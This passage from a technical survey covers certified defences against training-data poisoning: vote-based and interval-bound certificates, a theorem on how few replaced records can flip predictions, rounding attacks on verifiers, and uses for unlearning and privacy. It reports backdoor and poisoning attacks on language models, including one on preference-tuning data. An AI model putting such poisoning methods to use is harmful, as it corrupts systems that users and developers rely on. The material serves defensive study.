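The formula printed in the paper needs a correction because it gives the number of votes the target has when it ties with the leader, without subtracting the votes it started with. If the leader has 10 votes and the target has 6, the formula gives 8, but three changes are enough to make the target win. If the experiments used the formula unchanged, the validity results below may be too high wherever the target already had votes.

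In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 tools. They report that, for the median request, forcing a different valid tool call takes at least 249 changes to the training data, or 0.5% of it, which is close to the maximum of about 250 that 500 votes can guarantee. The copies probably agree so often partly because they all start from the same pretrained model. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

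The results are weaker for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies of each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Certified result, across the three models | Budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose first token can't change | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Average number of opening tokens that can't change | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
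| Prompts where the harmful first token can't win | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |

Adding a run-off between the leading tokens, a method from earlier work on classifiers, raised the lowest figure in the top row at budget 9 from 10% to 42%.

They also tried a real backdoor attack that altered 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the vote. Some of this protection may come from shorter training, since each copy trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

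The main obstacle is the computation needed to run the models. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 0.3 seconds with the original model and 150 seconds with 500 copies run one after another. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed, but every answer would still need 500 times the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 changes and the accuracy to 54%.

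The models can also vote on five-token phrases, which cuts the number of rounds for the validity check to a fifth. This risks splitting the vote among models that word the same answer differently. In the experiments, the certificates were about as strong as before and grew stronger later in the answer, where the models tended to produce stock refusals.

### Twenty hours or a few seconds

Sosnin and colleagues compared the two routes on MNIST against an adversary who flips labels. A vote of 3,000 models certified more than their interval bounds on a single network in every case they tested. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports that this vote certifies at least half of the test images as correct under 645 flips and has 93.9% accuracy on unaltered data. The interval bounds did better than Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear model only when few labels were flipped.

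Sosnin and colleagues estimate that the vote takes about 20 hours of training, at 0.4 minutes per model, while their own bounds take a few seconds. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports a lower time of 0.16 minutes per model, which comes to eight hours plus the time to learn the features. A developer can also train the models in parallel, but the vote still takes far more computation. It also takes more after training, because the developer has to store 3,000 models and run them for every prediction, compared with a single model for interval bounds.

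The comparison is imperfect because Sosnin and colleagues took the other two methods' results from published graphs, and their own network was smaller and used only 32 numbers per image.

### Certifying a model that nobody wanted

Most developers want to deploy one model trained on all their data, and a proof about a vote of small models doesn't apply to that model. The vote may also be much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, it classified 70% of images correctly with 50 shards and 45% with 1,000. Sosnin and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that it certifies a given model and training procedure, so a developer can also use it to analyse other people's defences.

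One reply is that a developer can deploy the vote itself, so the certificate covers exactly the system in use. Interval bounds also restrict training in practice, for example by favouring large batches.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if learning a task takes at least m clean records, no defence can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned records in a dataset of N. Partition aggregation can split the data into N/m shards, which gives each model just enough data, and the vote can then survive up to about N/(2m) changes. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

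I find this only partly reassuring.

A constant factor can still mean the difference between 50 poisoned records and 500, and real learners may need far more data than the best possible learner. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified more label flips with single models than with their ensembles, which shows that splitting the data can waste robustness a model already has.

The two routes can be combined. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used Sosnin and colleagues' gradient bounds to calculate how many flips each shard's model withstands, and this improved the certificates for small and medium numbers of shards. A developer could then use fewer, larger shards, which would require less computation and lose less accuracy. For ordinary networks, the gain depends on how tight the bounds on each model are. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become vacuous after only a few training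 steps, especially when there are many classes.

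## What incompleteness costs and why it is accepted

Interval bounds, partition-and-vote and most other certificates for realistic models are sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false property but fail to certify some true ones. Researchers accept this because a false certificate does more harm than a missing one, and because the exact alternatives work only on very small problems.

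### Two errors with different costs

Suppose a hospital's model classifies 1,000 scans, and 900 of its predictions would stay the same whichever feasible dataset the developer had used. A sound but incomplete method certifies 600 of these, and a doctor checks the other 400 scans. Because the method is incomplete, 300 of these checks are unnecessary. An unsound method certifies 950 predictions, including 50 that an adversary can change. The doctor then checks only 50 scans, but nobody at the hospital can tell which of the 950 certificates are false. An adversary who can tell will target the 50 falsely certified scans, so a 5% rate of false certificates is much worse than a 5% rate of random mistakes.

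This comparison assumes that someone checks the uncertified predictions. If the hospital instead rejects every model with a certified accuracy below 80%, it will reject some safe models and deprive patients of useful tools.

A method can instead keep completeness and give up soundness, as ordinary testing does. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that testing a deployed system by searching for attacks is a complete method if the system is declared safe whenever the search finds nothing. Such a test never withholds approval from a safe system, because there is no successful attack to find.

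### Improving a bound without a new proof

Sound bounds are easy to combine because if two boxes each contain every reachable set of parameters, their overlap does too. For example, if one method puts a parameter between 0.35 and 0.85 and another puts it between 0.40 and 0.95, it must lie between 0.40 and 0.85. At every training step, Sosnin and colleagues compute both plain interval bounds and CROWN's linear bounds, and keep the tighter limits. CROWN tends to be tighter for deep networks, while intervals can be tighter for shallow, wide ones. The rest of the proof needs only a valid box, so a developer can replace the bounding method without changing the rest.

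An exact solver that stops early also gives a valid bound. In the exact program of February 2026, the limits on intermediate values come from the same kind of calculation as the incomplete certificates. Sosnin and colleagues note that the solver's first relaxation is therefore at least as tight as those certificates. If a problem is too hard for the solver to finish, the exact method still gives an incomplete certificate, but it takes longer to run than an incomplete method.

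### What tighter bounds cost on 128 points

Sosnin and colleagues measured the trade-off between tightness and time on their problem with 128 training records and at most one label flip. The classifier has ten parameters and trains for 14 steps to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals from each method. Some methods analysed all 14 steps as one problem, while others split training into shorter windows.

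| Method | Steps per window | Total width | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear program | 1 | 311.3 | 66 |
| Linear program | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact constraints | 7 | 65.1 | 67,847 |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Retraining on every feasible dataset confirmed that the last row gives the true widths. The interval bounds are therefore 22 times too wide on this problem, but computing them was about 1,500 times faster than running the full exact program.

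The linear program relaxes both the switches and the products of unknowns. Restoring only the exact products barely helped, leaving a total width of 201.9. Restoring only the whole-number switches reduced the width to 16.6, so nearly all the looseness on this problem came from the fractional switches. The approximated products may matter more in deeper networks, which contain many more of them.

Windows of seven steps did worse than windows of five, even though longer windows should give tighter bounds. The solver probably hit its limit of one hour per problem on many of the seven-step windows. The full program was much faster because it starts from known parameters, so there are only 129 possible training runs. A later window starts from a box containing infinitely many possible starting points.

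The exact program is unnecessary for this problem in practice, because retraining on all 129 datasets is quicker. It is useful here as a standard for judging the other methods.

### Electricity use, retinal scans and steering angles

The exact method of February 2026 has so far worked on linear models with at most ten input features. Interval bounds work on much larger models, and computing them usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues tested these bounds on three applications.

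In the first experiment, a small neural network predicts household electricity use from 11 features after one training pass through a dataset of about two million records. The researchers tracked the bounds on its mean squared error during training. They varied one setting at a time while letting the adversary change the features of 100 records per batch by up to 0.01.

| Change in training | Effect on the bounds | Likely reason |
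|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Tighter | The 100 records are a smaller share of each batch, and one pass takes fewer steps |
| Wider or deeper network | Looser | The calculation combines more uncertain quantities |
| Higher learning rate | They loosen sooner, although the model also learns sooner | Each step adds more of the uncertainty in the gradient |

For regression models like this one, changing the features loosens the bounds more than changing the labels by the same amount, because labels affect only the gradient calculation, while features also affect the prediction that comes before it.

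The second application is a classifier that separates normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The researchers first trained it without the rarest kind of abnormality, drusen (small deposits under the retina). Then they added the drusen scans as suspect data and retrained only the last part of the network, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen.

The accuracy of the original model, which had never seen the suspect scans, is a useful baseline because once the certified accuracy falls below it, the developer can no longer prove that adding the new data was worth the risk. When only labels were changed, the certified accuracy fell to this baseline at about 600 altered scans. When only features were changed, it fell below the baseline at about 500 altered scans and changes greater than 0.02.

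The 600 scans were 20% of the drusen scans in each batch. But an adversary could put all the altered scans in the same batch, so across the whole dataset the certificate covers only 600 altered scans, or about 8% of the 7,754 drusen scans.

The paper also says that increasing the clipping limit κ, which caps the size of each record's gradient, raises certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. But by the paper's own formula, a larger κ gives each replaced record more influence, so the researchers probably mean that stricter clipping, or a smaller κ, has these effects.

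The third application is a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image of 39,600 values. The researchers trained it on five videos, then retrained its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, assuming that an adversary could alter the recorded angles. Retraining improved the predictions for the new video. The bounds on the error loosened as the number of suspect angles grew, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could be off.

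These applications show that incomplete certificates can give useful results on realistic data, but the training was unusually favourable to them. In two of the three, the suspect data affected only the last layers, and the certificates assume that the earlier layers were trained on clean data. Training was also short, with one pass through the data for the electricity model and two for each of the others. The same researchers trained their handwritten-digit classifier for only three steps, each on all 60,000 images.

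Voting methods, whose certificates are also incomplete, reach even larger models, such as the language models that Ghitu and Wicker certified.

### Where the exact method works, the incomplete ones prove nothing

Sosnin and colleagues judged the existing incomplete methods by comparing them with exact answers on their three small datasets. The incomplete methods gave only trivial guarantees, with a certified accuracy of 0%, in every setting where they had run the exact program.

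They attribute this to the small size of the datasets. On the iris data, for example, the adversary may replace 8 of 80 records, and training uses batches of 20. Interval bounds allow the full budget in every batch, so the bounds must cover the case where 8 of every 20 records are bad. That is 40% of each batch, although the adversary can replace only 10% of the dataset. In the electricity experiment, 100 suspect records make up only 1% of a batch of 10,000.

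Exact programs handle a few hundred records at most, while interval bounds usually need thousands of records per batch to prove anything. We therefore don't know how loose the bounds are on a problem like the retinal scans. They could be close to exact or, as on the 128 points, 22 times too wide.

### How to read a failure to certify

On a problem too large for an exact method, a developer can still limit the true worst case from both sides:

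damage from the best attack found ≤ true worst case ≤ certified bound.

Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 62%, and the best attack the developer can find lowers its accuracy to 85%. The worst-case accuracy is then between 62% and 85%. If a tighter method raises the certified accuracy to 70% and a better attack lowers the accuracy to 75%, the range shrinks to five points. If the two numbers meet, the developer knows the worst-case accuracy exactly, without having used an exact method.

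The size of the gap between the certified bounds and the damage done by known attacks doesn't show whether the bounds are loose or the attacks are weak. Even when attacks do little damage, stronger ones may exist, since the filters that Koh and colleagues broke had withstood every earlier attack.

Part of the gap can remain even if both the attack and the bounds are perfect, because certified accuracy usually comes from pointwise certificates. In the earlier example of the two towns, neither prediction got a pointwise certificate, even though no single attack could spoil both. Only a collective certificate can close this part of the gap.

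A developer can also use the gap to decide what to do next. For an input with no certificate, the first step is to look for an attack, because a successful one proves that the input is vulnerable. If the search finds none, a tighter bounding method may be worth the extra time for the few inputs that matter most. The developer should treat any inputs that remain undecided as possibly vulnerable.

### The √m limit

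Certification sometimes fails because the property is false, not because the bounds are loose. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that this is common for predictions that were already unreliable.

Suppose a developer draws m training examples at random, and the resulting model gets a certain test input wrong with probability μ. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show that an adversary can raise this probability to any chosen level ρ below 1 by replacing, on average, at most

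(2/μ) × √(m × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the examples. The table gives this number for ρ = 99%, with its share of the training set in brackets.

| Training examples (m) | μ = 50% | μ = 10% | μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 921 (9.2%) | 4,604 (46%) | More than m |
| 1 million | 9,207 (0.9%) | 46,036 (4.6%) | 460,361 (46%) |
| 100 million | 92,072 (0.09%) | 460,361 (0.5%) | 4.6 million (4.6%) |

The number of replacements grows only with the square root of m, so the adversary needs to replace a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. For a rare failure, however, the factor of 2/μ is so large that the result means little unless the dataset is huge.

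The attack goes through the examples in order. At each one, the adversary estimates the probability that training will end in failure if all the remaining examples are random. If some replacement would raise this probability by at least a small threshold τ, the adversary uses it. If the original example would lower the probability by at least τ, the adversary replaces it with one that doesn't.

Each replacement raises the probability by about τ on average, and the probability can't exceed 1, so the adversary can make only about 1/τ replacements. Each example left unchanged moves the probability by less than τ, and over m examples these random moves typically add up to at most about τ√m. If τ is somewhat smaller than μ/√m, these moves are unlikely to bring the probability from its initial value μ down to 0, and the adversary almost always succeeds. The number of replacements is then roughly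 √m/μ, as in the formula.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The training procedure is deterministic and runs in polynomial time.
- The adversary can draw new examples, knows their correct labels and can run the training procedure on any data.
- The budget is an average, so the adversary may need more replacements on some training sets.

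Every replacement has a correct label, so checking labels won't stop the attack. The attack also runs in polynomial time, so in theory a developer can't rely on the bad dataset being too hard to find. In practice, the attack would be far too slow for a large model. With a million examples, estimating the probabilities accurately enough could take millions of training runs for each example.

For certificates, though, only the existence of the bad dataset matters. With a million examples and μ = 50%, the average budget is 9,207. By Markov's inequality, the adversary needs more than ten times this average on at most 10% of training sets. So on at least 89% of training sets, replacing no more than 92,070 examples (9.2%) makes the prediction wrong. On those training sets, no sound method, exact or not, can certify the prediction as correct against that budget.

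The theorem also covers overall accuracy. If a fixed share of training sets already produces a model with an error above some level, an adversary whose budget also grows as √m can make nearly all training sets produce a model with an error above 99% of that level.

Gao and colleagues later prove that learning with certificates is possible whenever the adversary's budget grows more slowly than m, which includes √m and some larger budgets. This is compatible with the earlier result because Gao and colleagues assume that some model in the chosen class fits the data perfectly. With enough data, a good procedure then almost never fails, so μ tends towards zero and the budget in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's formula grows much faster than √m. If the budget is instead a fixed share of m, Gao and colleagues show that certified learning is impossible in general, even for linear classifiers. More clean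 data can therefore protect predictions only if they become more reliable as the dataset grows.

### Vacuous bounds and easily certified models

A certified accuracy of 0% is useless even if the method is sound, although it misleads nobody, since the developer can see that it proves nothing. If training longer makes the bounds vacuous, the developer can stop earlier. Interval bounds are valid after every training step, so the developer can see how the guarantee weakens as the model improves. As with other hyperparameters, the developer has to choose the stopping point without using the suspect data.

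A more serious objection is that certificates may push developers towards models that are easy to certify. Interval bounds are tighter for small networks, large batches, few passes and strict clipping, all of which can make a model less accurate. For example, suppose model A has 95% accuracy on clean data and 60% certified accuracy, while model B has 88% and 80%. A developer who ranks models by certified accuracy picks B and loses seven points of clean accuracy. But if A's true worst-case accuracy is 85%, A is better than B on clean data and may also be better under attack.

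Sometimes the simpler model really is more robust. Gao and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, choosing the poison separately for each test input. Models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, were often more vulnerable. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier for an adversary to change the answer for a single input. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to discourage close fitting, did not help.

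These experiments show that a preference for simple models can be justified, but not that the model with the highest certified accuracy is the most robust. A developer choosing between A and B should attack both and compare the full ranges. If the best attack lowers A's accuracy to 65%, B is safer, because its accuracy never drops below 80%. If no attack lowers A's accuracy below 90%, the choice depends on how much the developer values a proof.

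### Rounding errors

The argument for incomplete methods depends on their soundness, which the proofs establish only for exact arithmetic. In double precision, a common format for storing numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A computer therefore gets 0 for (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, but 1 for (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to break certificates that cover changes to a fixed model's input. They searched for inputs that a certificate covered but the running code misclassified. In the easier of their two settings, they succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for handwritten digits and up to 15% on a neural network. The certificates for the linear classifiers were exact in theory, so completeness does not protect against rounding. Jin and colleagues recommend computing certificates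 with intervals that account for the rounding.

This fixes errors in the certificate's calculation but not necessarily in the deployed model. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which may change the rounding. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave well in exact arithmetic but swap its classes on a particular machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack, and more precise verification doesn't help if the deployed network still rounds. The attack requires choosing the network's weights directly. A data poisoner has much less control over them, so creating such a network by poisoning alone may be hard.

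Ordinary rounding is still a problem for poisoning certificates because the order of operations can also vary during training. Two runs with the same data and seed may then return slightly different parameters, so M is not quite a function, although the proofs assume it is. Loose bounds may give some accidental protection. If the true worst-case margin is 0.3 and the certificate proves only 0.1, a rounding error of 0.001 in the final margin does no harm, but the same error could invalidate an exact certificate for a margin of 0.0001.

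*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows how to restore soundness for one family of certificates for fixed models. These certificates use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Rounding breaks this limit because it can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. The paper therefore bounds the total effect of rounding and includes it in the check, after ruling out numbers too large for the computer to store. The corrected method is sound but even less complete, because it certifies fewer inputs. A similar correction for poisoning certificates would have to cover the rounding in every gradient and parameter update, for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers.

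## The same guarantee applied to unlearning, privacy and generalisation

A certificate covers every dataset in T(D), whether the training data changes because of a poisoner, a customer or chance. Changing T(D) and P therefore gives guarantees for other uses, such as unlearning, privacy and generalisation.

| Use | T(D) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | D with up to n records removed | The prediction stays the same |
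| Privacy | D with up to n records replaced, for a series of budgets n | The prediction stays the same, or moves by at most a stated amount |
| Generalisation | D with up to n records replaced, for a series of budgets n | The loss on a test record moves by at most a stated amount |

### Answering queries while deletion requests wait

European data protection law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still reflect it. Machine unlearning aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without the record would, and approximate unlearning produces a statistically close one.

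SISA, a standard unlearning method, trains several models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the models that used a deleted record. Those models are offline during retraining. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* that an attacker could exploit this by sending many deletion requests at once. With 20 models, it takes about 72 requests for random records, on average, to take every model offline.

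A model with a certificate of stability under removal can keep answering while deletion requests are pending. In the five-label example, θ ends at 0.75 times the mean label, and the model outputs class 1 if θ is at least 0.4. Deleting one of the four 1s gives θ = 0.56, deleting two gives 0.50, and deleting three gives 0.38. The prediction is stable under any two deletions, so the developer can leave two requests pending and still give the same answer that a retrained model would. If each of the 20 models could tolerate ten deletions, the attacker would need at least 220 requests to stop them all from answering.

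This works only for certified queries, and only if retraining uses the same seed and leaves the remaining records in their original batches. Removal is easier to certify than replacement. Wicker and colleagues could certify predictions at budgets up to five times larger for removal on the retinal scans, and about twice as large on a film-review classifier. Network depth was a bigger obstacle. On 5.4 million credit card records, they needed batches of over a million records to certify 95% of a four-layer network's predictions at a budget of 50.

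Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that this is neither exact nor approximate unlearning. The parameters don't change, so anyone who obtains the model can still search it for traces of the deleted record. The certificate shows only that some of the model's answers match those a retrained model would give, and the developer still has to retrain eventually.

The answers can still reveal information about a person's record, because the developer computes the certificates from D, which includes the deleted records. If the system answers only when it has a certificate, one person's record may determine whether it answers.

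### Global and local sensitivity

Differential privacy, which Ma and colleagues used as a defence against poisoning, limits leaks of this kind. Its pure form, which omits the small extra allowance δ, ensures that replacing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. In private prediction, the developer trains the model normally and adds noise only to its answers.

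*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes how to choose the amount of noise. The global sensitivity of an answer is the most it can change between any two datasets that differ in one record. The developer adds noise from a Laplace distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with the size of the noise. Setting the distribution's scale to the global sensitivity divided by ε is enough for pure differential privacy.

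For a classifier that answers 0 or 1, the global sensitivity is 1, because at least one pair of neighbouring datasets leads to different answers. The developer adds the noise to the answer and releases 1 if the result is above 0.5. With ε = 1, the noise flips 30% of answers. With ε = 0.1, it flips 48%, so the released answer is little better than a coin toss.

Most predictions don't need that much protection, because replacing one record in D wouldn't change them. The local sensitivity at D is the most a prediction can change when one record of D is replaced. A certificate that a prediction is stable under one replacement proves that its local sensitivity at D is 0.

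Such answers still need noise, because the developer's choice of when to add it can reveal private data. Suppose a model predicts the majority label among 101 records, and 52 of the labels in D are 1s. Replacing any one record leaves at least 51, so the answer is stable and the developer releases 1 without noise. In a neighbouring dataset with 51 labels of 1, the answer is still 1, but one more replacement could change it, so the developer adds noise and releases 0 in 30% of cases. Anyone who sees a 0 knows that the dataset wasn't D. If they already know the other 100 records, they learn the last person's label.

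### Smooth sensitivity from certificates at growing budgets

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, solved this problem by making the amount of noise change only gradually from one dataset to the next. They define the smooth sensitivity as

SS(D) is the largest value, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of e^(−βk) × (the highest local sensitivity of any dataset within k replacements of D).

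Every dataset within k replacements of D is within k + 1 replacements of any neighbour of D, so moving to a neighbour changes SS by a factor of at most e^β. If β is at most ε/6, the developer can then add Cauchy noise with scale 6 × SS/ε. Cauchy noise produces very large values more often than Laplace noise does, which is necessary because even a small change in the scale of Laplace noise can change the probability of extreme values by an arbitrarily large factor.

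Calculating SS exactly would require examining datasets the developer doesn't have, but certificates give an upper bound. If a prediction is certified stable under n replacements, every dataset fewer than n replacements from D has local sensitivity 0. The first term that can be above 0 is therefore k = n, so SS is at most e^(−βn). The table shows the effect for a yes-or-no answer with ε = 1 and β = 1/6.

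| Replacements certified | Bound on SS | Answers the noise flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.036 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.0067 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.00024 | 0.09% |

Laplace noise based on the global sensitivity flips 30% of answers, so the new method is better only for predictions certified against at least 13 replacements. With ε = 0.1, that number rises to 134. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) calculate that Cauchy noise can't improve on Laplace noise unless the smooth sensitivity is below about 12% of the global sensitivity.

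The upper bound must also change gradually, or the noise leaks information again. Ghitu and Wicker prove that it does when the developer computes certificates at every budget. However, they recommend, as do Wicker and colleagues, saving time by computing certificates at fewer than ten budgets and using looser values in between, which breaks the proof. Suppose the developer computes certificates only at budgets 30 and 50. A prediction that is stable under 50 replacements in D may be stable under only 49 in a neighbour, where the developer has to fall back on the certificate for 30. The noise then flips 0.09% of answers on D and 2.6% on the neighbour, a ratio of 28, while ε = 1 allows only 2.7. A developer can avoid the problem by computing certificates at every budget up to a chosen maximum, as Sosnin and colleagues did on the two crescents for budgets from 1 to 15.

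### How much noise the certificates save

Wicker and colleagues tested private prediction on the retinal scans and on film reviews. For the reviews, they used the language model GPT-2 to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained a small network on them. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, and they certified some predictions at budgets of up to 50. One certified training run took 55 seconds, compared with 25 for an ordinary one. On the scans, accuracy stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with noise based on the global sensitivity.

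These gains may be overstated. The 2024 paper bounds the smooth sensitivity using a factor of e^(−2βk), while the later papers use e^(−βk), and the smaller factor leads to less noise. If the experiments used the smaller factor, the true ε for the same accuracy is up to about twice as large. Gaps between budgets could weaken the privacy further.

Each answer also uses up some privacy. By the simplest accounting, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10.

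Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to models that predict numbers, where the global sensitivity may be infinite. Their certificates give an interval for the prediction at each budget, and the distance between the far ends of neighbouring intervals bounds the local sensitivity. On California house prices with ε = 1, their average error was 4.5 times lower than with the global sensitivity. But an older approach, which averages models trained on separate shards of the data, did better under pure differential privacy.

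They also treat the trained parameters as the output and add noise to them once, at the end of training. The noise grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits only small models. For handwritten digits, they limited the problem to five digits, compressed each image to eight numbers and released 45 parameters. Their method beat the standard private training method, which adds noise to the gradients, in some comparisons where both used the same settings, but the standard method did better every time when they tuned it properly.

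### Stability as a property to certify

A model usually has a lower loss on its training records than on new ones, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Developers can estimate the gap with a test set. One way to prove an upper limit on it is to show that the training algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing any one training record barely changes the model's loss on any test record. The loss on a record then depends little on whether the model was trained on it, so the training loss should be close to the loss on new data.

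The classical definition, uniform stability, takes the largest such change over every possible dataset. Proofs of it usually need assumptions about the loss function and the step size that neural networks don't satisfy. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, instead fix the dataset D and define

s(D) = the largest change in loss on any test record when one record of D is replaced.

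This is the same optimisation problem, where T(D) allows one replacement and J is the change in loss. A valid parameter domain for a budget of one contains the original model and every model that one replacement can produce. If every model in the domain has a loss between 0.30 and 0.34 on a test record, one replacement can't change that loss by more than 0.04. A second version of s(D) averages over test records instead of taking the worst one, which usually gives a smaller number. In the crescents experiment, the worst test point lay far from any real data.

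### From one dataset to the distribution

The average gap over all the datasets a developer might have collected is at most the average of s over those datasets. The developer knows only one of them, and it may be unusually stable. Computing s for many fresh datasets would be wasteful, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrow the idea of smooth sensitivity. They define

B(D) is the largest value of s(D̃) × e^(−βk) over all datasets D̃ of the same size as D, where k is the number of records in which D̃ differs from D.

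B(D) is never below s(D), and replacing one record changes ln B by at most β. Their main theorem assumes that the m training records are independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D,

average gap ≤ B(D) × exp(β√(½ m ln(1/δ)) + mβ²/8).

This training procedure's average gap is at most a correction factor times the smoothed stability of the one observed dataset.

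The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, under which a quantity is rarely far from its average if it depends only slightly on each of many independent records. Here the quantity is ln B, and the first term in the exponent covers the chance that its value at D is below average. The second term accounts for moving from the average of ln B to the average of B. If the developer chooses β = 1/√m and δ = 5%, the correction factor is about 3.9 for a dataset of any size.

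To bound B(D), the developer again needs certificates at growing budgets. If D̃ differs from D in k records, the domain for a budget of k + 1 contains the models trained on D̃ and on all its neighbours, so the range of losses over that domain bounds s(D̃). Suppose m is 10,000, β is 0.01, and this range is 0.0001 × (k + 1). Multiplied by e^(−βk), the range peaks at 0.0037 near k = 100, and the correction factor raises the bound to 0.014. That is 143 times the certified value of s(D), 0.0001, mainly because the certified bounds are looser for datasets further from D. If the range stayed at 0.0001 for every k, the bound would be 0.0004.

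The developer can skip budgets here without harm, because the bound only has to be at least as large as B(D). In private prediction the bound has to be smooth, because it sets the noise, which other people can observe.

The bounds on the parameters and on s(D) are sound with certainty, but the theorem can fail with probability δ because D may be unrepresentative. The version that averages over test records adds a second risk of failure, η, because the developer has to estimate the average from a separate validation set. With δ and η both at 5%, as in the experiments, the final bound holds with a probability of at least 90%.

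The theorem also bounds the average gap over many possible datasets, while a developer usually cares about the gap for the model they trained. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for that gap, but it is much looser. With 500 training records and δ = 5%, it is at least 56 times the range of the model's possible losses on a single record after training on any dataset. Neither bound protects against poisoning, because an adversary's records aren't independent draws from the honest distribution.

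### Classification heads on language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on the crescents, handwritten digits, photographs and text. For the text, they used three language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, to turn Twitter posts into numbers. They then trained a classification head, a small network with one hidden layer of 16 units, on 500 posts to recognise hate speech. The language models stayed fixed, and the certificate covers only the head.

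They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds and close to numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. On the crescents, one of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap. Their bounds loosened with more layers and training steps, as interval bounds usually do, and tightened with stricter gradient clipping. For 500 training records and 100 steps, computing the bounds at 100 budgets took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds.

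The small validation sets limit how tight these bounds can be. With 500 validation records and 100 budgets, the allowance for estimation error is at least 3.9% of the full range of losses that training on any dataset could produce. With β = 1/√m, the correction factor raises this to 15%, so even perfect certificates couldn't prove a smaller gap.
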